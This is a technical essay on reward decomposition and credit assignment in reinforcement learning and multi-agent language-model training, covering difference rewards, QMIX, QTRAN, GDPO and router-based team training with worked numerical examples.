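Builders may accept some illusion of control because it can make learning easier. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) gave one neural network a separate output, or "head", for each part of the reward. In the basic version, each head uses Q-learning and the agent takes the action with the highest total value across the heads. They acknowledged that this generally does not produce an optimal policy, but they accepted that because each head had a much simpler function to learn.

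On a small fruit-collecting task, this design learned faster than the same network trained on the undivided reward. It worked best when the heads evaluated a random policy instead of using Q-learning.

The group then used random-policy values for *Ms. Pac-Man*, an Atari game that had been very hard for learning programs. Nearly 1,800 small learners each estimated the value of reaching one position in a maze, and the system combined these estimates based on the objects at those positions. It scored 25,304 points from the standard start, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. From random starts it scored 23,770, against 15,375 and 2,251. The group also reached the game's maximum of 999,990, but only by recording successful sequences of moves and replaying them, which would not work in a new situation.

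The divided agent did much better here than agents with an undivided reward, partly because its builders told it which objects mattered, where they were and roughly what each was worth. Object locations alone were not enough for a high score, since another learning program that also received them scored 2,423.

Its learners could still combine badly. In an early version, the score climbed to about 10,000 and then fell as training continued. When only a few pellets remained, the values for avoiding ghosts outweighed the values for eating, and the agent struggled to finish a level. The builders rebalanced the objectives by hand, guided by the final score. They put the food values on a scale from 0 to 1 and reduced the ghost penalty from 1,000 to 10.

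Several later designs return to evaluating the policy that the whole agent follows. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) does so and points out that each head in the Hybrid Reward Architecture is optimal only for its own component. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) trains separate estimates for a robot and updates each one using the action that is best overall. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also stresses that each update must use the global policy.

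### Several rewards for one language model

Developers now often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer, one for a required format and one for a short response. A common method is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, each response receives a total score, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The size of the adjustment depends on each response's *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

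This set-up seems to rule out the illusion of control. Every reward scores complete responses written by a single model, so no component has to predict how the model will continue. The rewards are not sub-agents, because they don't choose anything. But training on their sum can go wrong in other ways.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that GRPO can discard information about how the rewards differ. Suppose a prompt has two responses and there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether their total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although the better response meets one goal in the first case and both in the second. Their method, GDPO, calculates an advantage for each reward separately and then adds them. In the second case it gives −1.41 and 1.41, before a final rescaling across all the prompts in a batch.

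They compared the methods by training the model DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems. One reward was for a correct answer and the other was for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They also tried a conditional version, in which a response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct. The results below are for problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

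| Training | Correct answers | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, GRPO made responses much shorter but less accurate. Training still succeeded by the sum of the two rewards, which rose on these problems from an average of about 0.70 (55.4% correct plus 14.4% within the limit) to about 1.48. A short wrong answer earned 1 point, the same as a long correct one. If users care more about correct answers than short ones, the sum is the wrong global objective.

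Liu and colleagues found that reducing the weight of the length reward to three quarters or a half had little effect on how often responses exceeded the limit. Only a reduction to a quarter made a clear difference. The conditional reward worked better because a short wrong answer no longer earned anything. But it changed the objective itself and required someone to decide which goal came first.

Which reward the model masters first depends on the task. In these experiments, it was the length reward. *SAW* (2026) describes a model learning to use software tools. The model's correctness reward levelled off early, while its format reward kept changing. Once nearly all responses earn the same amount from one reward, that reward no longer helps to distinguish them, and the others dominate training.

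Calculating advantages separately also has a drawback. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, treats separate calculation as an approximation to training on the combined reward. The approximation ignores how the rewards vary together, but the resulting error is small if the rewards are nearly independent, if there are few of them, or if the model writes many responses to each prompt.

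Developers are more likely to have an illusion of control when they train separate components and combine them afterwards. For example, they can train a copy of the model for each value, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and then blend the copies' parameters. *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (2025) reports that the parameters can interfere with one another, and presents a method meant to make the copies' changes more independent before they are combined. Like the dollar learner, each copy learned as if its value were the only one, but here the damage comes from mixing parameters rather than from adding up incompatible forecasts.

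*MAVIS* (2025) is closer to Q-decomposition. It trains a separate value model for each objective and combines their estimates while the language model is writing. Whether the combination can go wrong in the same way depends on the continuation each estimate is based on. If every estimate is based on the same language model writing the rest, the estimates add up correctly for that model, as with agnostic advisors. If each is based on a writer devoted to that one objective, the total may be too high. For example, a half-written reply might have room to end with a joke or a technical detail, but not both. The humour estimate could be based on the joke and the accuracy estimate on the detail, so the partial reply would get credit for both endings. Comparing the combined estimates with the scores of the finished replies could test for this.

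## Rewarding each member of a team for its contribution

The learners in Q-decomposition shared one body, and an arbitrator made the final choice of action. Most teams have no arbitrator, so each sub-agent chooses its own actions, and the builder influences those choices mainly through each sub-agent's reward.

Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center studied how to choose those rewards. Game theory usually starts from the players' rewards and works out what will happen. In *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, Wolpert and Tumer instead started from a measure of the whole system's performance and looked for rewards that would lead learning agents to raise it. They called such a system a *collective*. Each agent's "private utility" corresponds to the local objective $g_i$, and the system's "world utility" corresponds to the global objective $G$.

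### Aligned and learnable

In *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer and Agogino (2002) require a local reward to be "aligned" with the world utility and "learnable".

A reward is aligned if it rises exactly when the agent's own change of action raises $G$, with everyone else's actions held fixed:

$$\operatorname{sgn}\big[g_i(a_i',a_{-i})-g_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big]=\operatorname{sgn}\big[G(a_i',a_{-i})-G(a_i,a_{-i})\big].$$

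*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a system *factored* when this holds for every agent. A factored system has no internal misalignment, because no agent can raise its own $g_i$ while lowering $G$.

Selfish rewards, which count only the agent's own results, often fail this requirement, as they did in the earlier game of own and shared work. The account gives the example of rush-hour traffic, where the world utility adds up how quickly everyone arrives. Metering lights at the entrances would improve the flow of traffic, but each driver would gain by ignoring them.

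A builder can avoid the conflict by paying every agent $G$ itself. That reward is aligned by definition, but it can be very hard to learn from. An agent's reward should depend mostly on its own action, so that the agent can tell which of its actions worked. Roughly, the learnability of a reward is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{change in } g_i \text{ when only agent } i \text{ acts differently}}{\text{change in } g_i \text{ when only the other agents act differently}}.$$

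Suppose 100 agents can each help, which adds 1 to $G$, or do nothing, and all choose at random while they are learning. The other 99 agents' choices make $G$ vary with a standard deviation of about 5, so the 1 point a single agent adds is hard to detect. An agent rewarded with $G$ would have to try each action about 200 times before the effect of helping was twice the typical error in its measurement. With 10,000 agents, it would have to try each about 20,000 times. An agent rewarded only for its own help would have to try each action just once.

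In general, no reward can meet both requirements perfectly. Suppose two agents each choose a number and $G$ is the product of the two numbers. Raising the first number raises $G$ if the second is positive and lowers it if the second is negative, so a reward that depended only on the first agent's number would be wrong in one of the two cases.

### The difference reward

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* proves that a system is factored exactly when each agent's reward is a function of $G$ and the other agents' actions that increases with $G$. A builder can therefore start from $G$ and subtract any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own action. The most useful quantity to subtract is the part of $G$ that the other agents account for, since that part is the noise. One way to estimate it is to ask what $G$ would have been if agent $i$ had taken some fixed default action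 $c_i$, such as doing nothing. This gives the *difference reward*:

$$D_i(a) = G(a_i,a_{-i}) - G(c_i,a_{-i}).$$

The second term is the same whatever agent $i$ does. So if the agent switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$,

$$D_i(a_i',a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i,a_{-i}) = G(a_i',a_{-i}) - G(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The reward and the global objective change by the same amount, so the reward is aligned for any choice of default.

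In the example with 100 agents, the contributions of the other 99 appear in both terms and cancel, so each agent earns 1 for helping and 0 for doing nothing. The noise cancels less completely when the agents' contributions depend on one another, but in a very large system most contributions hardly do. For example, the effect of a Los Angeles worker on the country's output hardly depends on what someone in Peoria, Illinois, is doing, so the subtraction removes nearly all of the first person's influence from the second person's reward.

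The original name for this reward was the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The choice of default affects learnability but not alignment. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, recommend subtracting the average of $G$ over the agent's possible actions, which under some approximations gives the clearest signal of any reward of this kind but is harder to calculate. Vidal, in lecture slides on the theory, suggests using the agent's average action as the default, as a compromise.

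### Ten agents and one resource

Ten agents can each use a shared resource, such as a network link. If $k$ of them use it, it is worth $10-k$ to each user and nothing to the others. The global objective is the total value:

$$G = k(10-k).$$

A selfish agent joins if it would gain by joining. The ninth user gains 1 and a tenth would gain nothing, so the number of users settles at 9 and $G$ is 9.

Now let each agent earn the difference reward, with "stay out" as the default. An agent that stays out earns 0. Each user earns

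$$D_i = k(10-k) - (k-1)\big(10-(k-1)\big) = 11-2k.$$

| Users | Value to each user | Global objective | Difference reward for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | −1 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | −7 |

The fifth user earns 1 by joining, but a sixth would lose 1. So users stop joining at 5, where $G$ reaches its maximum of 25.

The formula $11-2k$ equals $(10-k)-(k-1)$. The first part, $10-k$, is what the agent gets from the resource. The second, $k-1$, is the total loss it causes the others, since each of the other $k-1$ users loses 1 when the agent joins. The difference reward works like a road toll that charges each driver for the delay they cause.

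The agents' rewards do not add up to $G$: with 5 users they total 5, while $G$ is 25. In Q-decomposition the separate rewards had to add up to the global reward because an arbitrator summed the agents' estimates. Here no arbitrator does this, and each reward only has to change with $G$ when its own agent changes its action. An agent's reward can even fall when $G$ rises, as happens when the fifth user joins and the other four drop from 3 points each to 1.

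An agent rewarded with $G$ would also have a reason to become the fifth user, because joining raises $G$ from 24 to 25. But if two other agents leave at the same time, only 3 users remain and $G$ falls to 21, so the agent may conclude that joining was a mistake. Its difference reward in that case would be 5, which correctly favours joining.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* shows that when no agent in a factored system can gain by changing its action alone, no single agent can raise $G$ either. Alignment therefore guarantees only that $G$ is at a local maximum in this situation, and two agents changing their actions together might still raise it.

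### A test with faulty devices

Tumer and Wolpert tried these rewards on a problem with 100 to 1,000 agents. Each agent controlled one inaccurate measuring device and decided whether to include it in a group. The aim was to find a group whose average error was as close to zero as possible. All the agents used the same very simple learning rule, so that only the rewards differed.

Over runs of 200 steps, agents rewarded with the shared score had difficulty learning and did worse than a plain search that tried new groups and kept the best so far. The agents whose reward subtracted the average of $G$ over their own actions did best, and their lead over the search grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of twenty at 1,000 devices.

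The version with a fixed default did less well. As the number of devices grew, its results improved at about the same rate as those of agents choosing at random. Every reward in this comparison was aligned, so the results differed because some rewards were easier for the agents to learn from. A builder who removes the conflict between $g_i$ and $G$ may therefore still be far from a system that raises $G$.

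### Teams that learn who contributed what

A team can try to learn each agent's contribution instead of calculating it. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers developed several ways to do this while training small teams to play games with a single shared score.

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, began with the failures of two simple designs. In the first, one central learner chooses the whole team's actions. This sometimes produced a *lazy agent*, a member that did little while the other did useful work. They give the example of a two-player football team rewarded for goals. Once one player is the better scorer, shots by the other tend to make the team's results worse, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting and gets no chance to improve.

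The lazy player shares the team's goal, and at its present skill its shots do hurt the team, so it is not internally misaligned. The problem is that training evaluates the player's experiments by their immediate effect on a teammate who is already competent.

In the second design, each agent learns separately from the shared score. An agent then receives points for things its teammate did out of its sight, and it may attribute those points to its own actions at the time.

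The group's solution, the *value decomposition network*, gives each agent its own estimate $Q_i$ of how good an action is, based only on what that agent has observed. Training fits the sum of these estimates to the team's results:

$$Q_{tot} \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the history of what agent $i$ has seen and done. Suppose the two agents' estimates are 2 and 3 but the team goes on to earn 8. The total was 3 too low, so training raises both estimates. If the points came from something only the first agent could see, its estimate will be able to predict them the next time and the second agent's will not. Over many games, most of the credit moves to the first agent.

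After training, the agents no longer need the sum, because it is highest when each agent picks the action with its own highest estimate. Russell and Zimdars also added up estimates, but they gave each learner a separate reward, whereas here the team has only one reward and learns how to divide its value.

Sunehag and colleagues tested pairs of agents in small mazes where each could see only four squares ahead and two to either side. There were three games:

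- In Fetch, the team scored 3 points when an agent picked up an object and 5 when it brought the object back.
- In Switch, the agents started at opposite ends of a map and had to get past each other, in some versions through a single narrow corridor. The team scored a point each time one of them reached its goal.
- In Checkers, one agent earned the team 10 points for an apple and lost 10 for a lemon, while the other earned or lost only 1. The less sensitive agent did best for the team by clearing away lemons and leaving the apples.

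Over ten runs of 50,000 episodes on each of seven tasks, the designs with value decomposition did much better than the single controller or the separate learners. In Fetch, each agent's estimate rose just before its own deliveries, although the game did not attribute points to individual agents.

Even with value decomposition, a pair of agents with separate networks still had a lazy member in the one-corridor version of Fetch. Pairs learned that task perfectly when the agents shared a network and each received a label for its role. Sharing a network helps because anything one agent learns is immediately available to the other. In Checkers, however, sharing caused problems because one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

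### QMIX

A sum can't represent a task in which one agent's good action is worth much more when its teammate also acts well. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced the sum with a neural network that can combine the estimates in more complicated ways. They kept one restriction, that the team's estimated value must never fall when an individual estimate rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

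Mixing of this kind is called *monotonic*. QMIX achieves it by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network. A second network sets these weights from the full state of the game, which is available in training but not to the agents during play. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of the method, explains that the state does not go straight into the mixing network because the restriction should apply only to the agents' estimates, and a change in the state may raise or lower the team's value.

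Because of the restriction, the agents can still act separately. If each one picks its own highest-rated action, the result is also the best joint action according to $Q_{tot}$. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the *individual-global-max* condition. Both a sum and a monotonic mixture guarantee it.

A two-step game shows what QMIX gains over a sum. In the first step, one agent chooses which of two games the pair will play. The first game gives a reward of 7 whatever they do. In the second, the reward is 0 if both choose A, 1 if they choose differently and 8 if both choose B. If they try all the combinations equally often, the average reward is 0.5 when a given agent chooses A, 4.5 when it chooses B and 2.5 overall. The best-fitting sum therefore predicts 4.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5 when both choose B. Since 6.5 is less than 7, a team using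 the sum takes the first game. In the experiment, the value decomposition network did this and got 7, while QMIX estimated the second game correctly and got 8.

Rashid and colleagues also tested QMIX on battles in the video game *StarCraft II*. Each agent controlled one unit and saw only part of the battlefield. The shared reward was the damage done to enemy units, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for killing them all.

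- Separate learners failed to win consistently on any of six maps.
- Value decomposition won most of its battles on two maps, where each side had five or eight identical soldiers. It learned to concentrate fire on one enemy at a time. On two maps with mixed units, it could not match a fixed rule of attacking the nearest enemy.
- QMIX was the best or level with the best on every map. On one with mixed units, it learned to send its close-combat fighters forward to block the enemy while the others shot from a safe distance.

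All the agents earned the same score from the start, so these results are about credit assignment and coordination and are only limited evidence for the 2022 claim.

### A game that defeats both methods

*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a game that both value decomposition and QMIX get wrong. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and the table gives their shared score.

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
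|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **First agent: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **First agent: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The team scores highest when both agents choose A. But suppose it learns from play in which every combination of actions occurs equally often. An agent that chooses A then averages (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33, while one that chooses B or C averages −12/3 = −4. The best-fitting sum ranks the actions by these averages, so both agents choose B or C and score 0 instead of 8.

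In the experiment, the value decomposition network learned somewhat different numbers, but it also ranked A last for both agents. Its agents chose C and B and scored 0.

QMIX fails because the game is not monotonic. If the second agent chooses A, the first agent gains 20 points by choosing A instead of B. If the second agent chooses B, the first agent loses 12 points by making the same choice. A monotonic mixture has to rank A and B in the same order in both cases. In the experiment, QMIX estimated a value of −8.08 for every combination containing an A, close to the true average of those five results, −8.

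The result also depends on how often the agents try each action. If the other agent chooses A with probability $p$, A averages $20p-12$ and B averages $-12p$, so A looks better once $p$ exceeds 0.375. If the agents explore all actions equally, $p$ is one third, just below that threshold. A team that tried A slightly more often could learn to choose it, even with a sum.

QTRAN solves this by learning the value of joint actions in a separate network, with no restriction on how individual actions combine. The agents' own estimates must add up to the correct value for the best joint action, and to at least the true value for every other joint action. In this game, the two agents' estimates for A were 3.84 and 4.16, which add up to the correct score of 8. Their estimates for one of the mismatched pairs added up to 6.13, far above the true −12, but this error did no harm because 6.13 is still less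 than 8.

Son and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger tasks. In one, a team of predators gained a point when at least two caught the prey together and lost between 0.5 and 1.5 points when one caught it alone. With four predators and the higher penalties, agents trained with value decomposition or QMIX learned to run away from the prey. QTRAN's agents generally learned to hunt together, but in the hardest version the basic form of QTRAN never reached a positive score and only a modified form kept improving.

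*Weighted QMIX* (2020) was a later attempt to go beyond monotonic mixing. In *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025), the original QMIX and a newer method, QPLEX, both failed to represent a similar table with 12 in place of 8. QTRAN and a method without the monotonic restriction represented it correctly.

A difference reward would not necessarily help a team in the original game either. If both agents are choosing B, one that switched to A alone would lower the score from 0 to −12. Its difference reward would fall by the same 12 points, so it would stay with B. The agents still have to coordinate, even though the reward is perfectly aligned.

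### The cost of a counterfactual

Calculating a difference reward requires a counterfactual: what $G$ would have been if the agent had taken its default action. This is easy to calculate in the resource example because the builder has a formula for $G$. In a football match, however, nobody can observe how many goals the team would have scored without one of its players. Sunehag and colleagues gave one reason for learning a decomposition instead: difference rewards can be impractical because they require knowledge of the system's state.

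The original theory requires less than this objection might suggest. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* stresses that the builder does not have to predict how events would have unfolded without the agent. The builder only has to take the record of what happened, replace everything the agent could have affected with fixed values, and calculate $G$ for the altered record. The altered record may describe something that could never happen.

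But the builder has to know everything the agent could have affected. Suppose five agents want to use the resource in the earlier example, and one of them can lock out another. If it does, there are 4 users and $G$ is 24; otherwise there are 5 and $G$ is 25. A careless builder might remove only that agent and leave everyone else as they were.

- After a lockout, the careless calculation leaves 3 users, and the agent's reward is 24 − 21 = 3.
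- Without a lockout, it leaves 4 users, and the reward is 25 − 24 = 1.

The agent would earn more by locking out its teammate, although this lowers $G$. The correct calculation also holds the teammate's use of the resource fixed, for example by treating the teammate as absent in both cases. The amount subtracted is then 21 either way, so the agent earns 3 for locking out the teammate and 4 for leaving it alone, and its reward is aligned with $G$ again.

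If the builder has to estimate the counterfactual with a model, the effect of an error depends on whether it changes with the agent's action. Suppose the model's estimate of $G$ without the fifth user is 26, when the true value is 24. That agent's reward for joining is then −1 instead of 1. If the estimate is also 26 when the agent stays out, the reward for staying out is −2, so joining is still better. But if the estimate is correct when the agent stays out, the reward for staying out is 0, and the agent stays out even though joining would raise $G$.

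The calculation can also take a lot of computation. A team of ten needs one value of $G$ for what happened and up to ten more for what would have happened with each agent in turn replaced by its default. Trainers of language models also sometimes reward marginal contribution, and there each value may require another run of the task. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combined difference rewards with reward shaping, which gives agents extra hints as they learn. Shaping of the kind they used does not change the equilibria, but it ordinarily requires knowledge of the task. Vidal thought it was still unclear how well the whole approach would work in more complex domains.

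### Errors in the global objective

Even a perfect difference reward carries over every error in $G$. Suppose that each use of the resource also affects people outside the system by an amount $c$, which $G$ leaves out. The value to the people responsible is then

$$U = k(10-k) + ck.$$

First suppose each use does 4 points of harm, so $c=-4$. Nine selfish users give a $U$ of 9 − 36 = −27. Agents given the difference reward stop at 5 users, for a $U$ of 25 − 20 = 5. This is a large improvement, although 3 users would be best, with a $U$ of 9. Better alignment with $G$ has reduced external misalignment but not removed it.

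If each use instead does 8 points of good, nine selfish users give a $U$ of 9 + 72 = 81, the highest possible. The difference reward again stops entry at 5, where $U$ is 25 + 40 = 65. The reward still raises $G$ from 9 to 25, as its designer intended, but the people responsible lose 16 points. The *StarCraft* reward could go wrong similarly. It counted damage to the enemy but gave no points for keeping the team's own units alive, so a player who cared about casualties couldn't be sure that better teamwork would reduce them.

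## Language models trained together on a shared result

Difference rewards can take a lot of compute to calculate for language models, so developers often use simpler ones. One of the simplest gives an agent an incentive to work against its own team.

The studies below score a team by whether it gets the right answer or completes the task. They therefore test whether joint training raises $G$, but a higher score does not imply lower external misalignment. For example, a mathematics team can earn its full reward for a correct final number even if its explanation is wrong and does not help a student who wants to learn the method.

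### Agents that compete to be selected

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies teams in which several language models each answer the same question and a *router* picks one answer to send out. Only that answer receives a grade, $G$. The router scores the answers and favours those with higher scores, but a high-scoring answer can still be wrong.

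After each question, training adjusts agent $i$'s parameters in the direction $\Psi_i X_i$, where $\Psi_i$ is the direction that makes the answer the agent just wrote more likely and $X_i$ is its training signal. A positive signal makes similar answers more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Individual adjustments vary by chance, but Ben-Gal and Tong call the signal *gradient-correct* if the average adjustment points in the direction that raises the team's expected grade fastest.

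*Shared reward* gives every agent $G$, which yields the correct gradient. *Winner-take-all* gives $G$ only to the agent whose answer the router picked. An agent can then increase its reward by getting picked more often, even when its answer displaces a better one.

Suppose a team has two agents, A and B, and B's answers are correct 80% of the time. A can write in a plain style or a confident one. The confident style makes A slightly less accurate, but the router is more likely to choose A's answers when they use it.

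| | A writes plainly | A writes confidently |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the router picks A | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that A's answer is correct | 60% | 50% |
| A's winner-take-all reward | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| B's winner-take-all reward | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Team's expected grade | 0.74 | 0.59 |

If A writes confidently with probability $q$, its own expected reward is $0.18 + 0.17q$, while the team's expected grade is $0.74 - 0.15q$. Winner-take-all therefore pushes $q$ up when it should push it down. The two slopes differ by 0.32, which is exactly what B loses when A switches styles. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this holds in general. If $W_j$ is agent $j$'s expected winner-take-all reward, the error in agent $i$'s average adjustment is

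$$b_i = -\nabla_{\theta_i}\sum_{j\neq i} W_j,$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the agent's parameters. Training moves the agent towards whatever takes the most reward from its teammates, on top of what helps the team.

This is internal misalignment, and shared reward removes it. Ben-Gal and Tong compared winner-take-all with shared reward in eight small artificial systems where they could calculate the gradients exactly, and winner-take-all ended lower in all eight.

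The error disappears if the router ignores what the agents write. If the router picked A half the time regardless of style, A would earn 0.30 for writing plainly and 0.25 for writing confidently, so plain writing would be better for A as well as for the team.

### Estimating a contribution from one grade

Shared reward is noisy in a large team. As with the difference reward, a builder can subtract from it a quantity that does not depend on the agent's own answer. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this leaves the average adjustment unchanged, so it can help only by reducing noise.

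They mainly subtract the team's expected grade if the router chose among the other candidates. Without A in the example, the router always sends B's answer, and the expected grade is 0.8. A's contribution is then −0.06 when it writes plainly and −0.21 when it writes confidently. The team would do better without A in either case, but the signal correctly scores the confident style 0.15 lower.

The practical difficulty is that the grader sees only one answer. Ben-Gal and Tong start from a model's guess $\hat\mu_j$ of the grade each candidate $j$ would get. They then correct the guess whenever the router happens to pick that candidate:

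$$\hat g_j = \hat\mu_j + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{I=j\}}{p_j}\,(G-\hat\mu_j).$$

Here $I$ is the candidate the router picked, $p_j$ is the probability of its picking $j$, and $\mathbf{1}\{I=j\}$ is 1 if it did pick $j$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model guesses 0.5 for an answer that is in fact correct, and the router picks that answer 20% of the time. The estimate stays at 0.5 in four cases out of five, and in the fifth it is 0.5 + 0.5/0.2 = 3. The average is 1, the true grade. Agent $i$'s estimated contribution is then

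$$\hat\Delta_i = \sum_j p_j\,\hat g_j - \sum_{j\neq i} p_j^{-i}\,\hat g_j,$$

where $p_j^{-i}$ is the probability of picking $j$ when agent $i$'s answer is not among the candidates.

The estimate is correct on average but can vary widely. If the router picks the same answer only 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.5 in 99 cases out of 100 and 50.5 in the other. Such small probabilities become common once a learned router becomes confident. In tests on mathematics problems, this estimate gave adjustments 1.9 times as noisy as shared reward early in training and 15.4 times as noisy after training. The exact contribution, which Ben-Gal and Tong could calculate only by grading every answer, would have been about a quarter as noisy as shared reward early on and half as noisy later.

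They traced the noise to the second sum. In the first sum, multiplying by $p_j$ cancels the division by $p_j$, but in the second the ratio $p_j^{-i}/p_j$ remains and can be very large. Their "hybrid" signal therefore keeps the correction in the first sum and uses plain guesses in the second. This makes the signal a biased measure of an agent's contribution, but its average adjustment is still correct.

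They set each guess to the proportion of other answers to the same question that ended in the same number. The hybrid was then 0.66 times as noisy as shared reward early in training and 0.80 times as noisy after training. The advantage disappeared when the guesses came from the router's own learned model, and the hybrid became nearly twice as noisy as shared reward when they standardised the signals as GRPO does. This is a serious restriction because GRPO is widely used.

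### Three agents and nine agents

Ben-Gal and Tong trained their teams on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The agents were copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, each with its own added trainable parameters. Before training, they solved 51% to 61% of the problems.

With three agents, the less noisy signal did not help. After 500 updates, average accuracy had risen by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.3 with the hybrid and 3.4 with the original contribution estimate, but these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. All four predictions that Ben-Gal and Tong had recorded about this training failed. Shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid here, so there was little noise to remove.

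The noise in shared reward grows with team size, so the next experiment used teams of nine. Three agents in each team stayed untrained, and the other six formed two groups of three identical copies. In each group, one copy learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all, and one from a version of the contribution estimate that used agreement between answers as its guess. The copies in a group had the same questions, the same picked answers and the same grades, so only the training signal differed.

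| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Contribution estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 |

The numbers are average changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The planned test covered the three lowest learning rates, where the copy trained on its own contribution beat the copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At a learning rate of 0.00002, four of the ten shared-reward copies finished more than 5 points below their starting accuracy, but none of the contribution copies did.

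Winner-take-all also beat shared reward on average at every learning rate, even though it sets agents against their team. The router in this experiment picked at random, so agents could not improve their chances of being selected. Winner-take-all therefore had no bias, and it was less noisy than shared reward. The experiment tests credit assignment and provides no evidence about conflict. When Ben-Gal and Tong looked for the bias in language models with a learned router, they could not distinguish it statistically from zero. The case that competing agents learn to seek selection still rests on a good proof and eight small systems, and nobody yet knows how large the effect is in practice.

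### A planner and a tool-user

In many teams, the agents build one answer in stages instead of competing to supply it, which makes credit harder to define. If a planner and a tool-user are each worth 0 alone but 1 together, then each contributes 0 or 1 depending on whether the other is present. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that when agents interact like this, no fixed number per agent can account for the value of every possible group.

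*Bridging the Capability Gap* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by training each agent directly on how well it suits the other. One agent, the planner, breaks a task into subgoals, such as calculating the number of units in a building. The other, the tool-user, turns each subgoal into a command, such as asking a calculator for 15 × 8. Developers usually train the two separately on worked examples, so the planner may learn to write subgoals that the tool-user cannot follow.

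Their method, MOAT, first gives both agents this ordinary training and then alternates between two steps:

1. The planner writes 15 plans for each task. Training measures how readily the tool-user would produce the correct commands from each plan, and teaches the planner to prefer the best-scoring plan to the worst.
2. The tool-user writes commands for the same plans. A larger model compares them with a known solution and corrects any that fail, and the tool-user trains on the results.

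The score for a plan is the tool-user's *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected it would find the correct commands. For commands made up of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$, a task $x$ and a plan $s$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},x,s)\right).$$

The perplexity is 2 if the tool-user gives each correct token a probability of one half, and 1 if it gives each one a probability of 1.

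Zhu and colleagues state in two lemmas that improving either the planner or the tool-user while the other stays fixed never lowers the expected reward. Since the reward has an upper limit, they conclude that the loop must converge.

The planner's lemma depends on replacing the true reward with perplexity. The proof treats the two objectives as equivalent because perplexity and reward are negatively correlated, but that correlation doesn't guarantee that the plan with lower perplexity has the higher reward. Suppose a problem has two valid solutions and the reference answer uses one of them. With plan A, the tool-user writes the reference solution 40% of the time and the other valid solution 10% of the time. With plan B, it writes them 30% and 60% of the time. Plan B succeeds in 90% of attempts and plan A in 50%. But perplexity depends only on the reference solution, so if nothing else differs,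 the first step trains the planner to prefer A.

The lemma is more plausible if a task has a single correct sequence of commands, because lower perplexity then means a higher chance of writing that sequence. But the proof assumes that each round of training improves the planner in general, although the planner is trained on only a finite sample of plans. Zhu and colleagues found that performance dropped on two of their benchmarks when the planner wrote 5 plans per task, and they suggest that even the best of so few may be wrong.

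The tool-user's lemma has a similar gap. Training raises the average log-probability of the corrected commands, but that doesn't necessarily raise the proportion of tasks solved. Even if both lemmas held, the loop could settle at a point where neither agent can improve alone, like the team stuck on B in the QTRAN game.

The experiments provide better support than the proofs. The baseline is Agent Lumos, which divides the work in the same way but trains the agents separately. "Held-in" tasks come from the three benchmarks that supplied training data, and "held-out" tasks come from three others. Each benchmark covers mathematics, question answering or website use.

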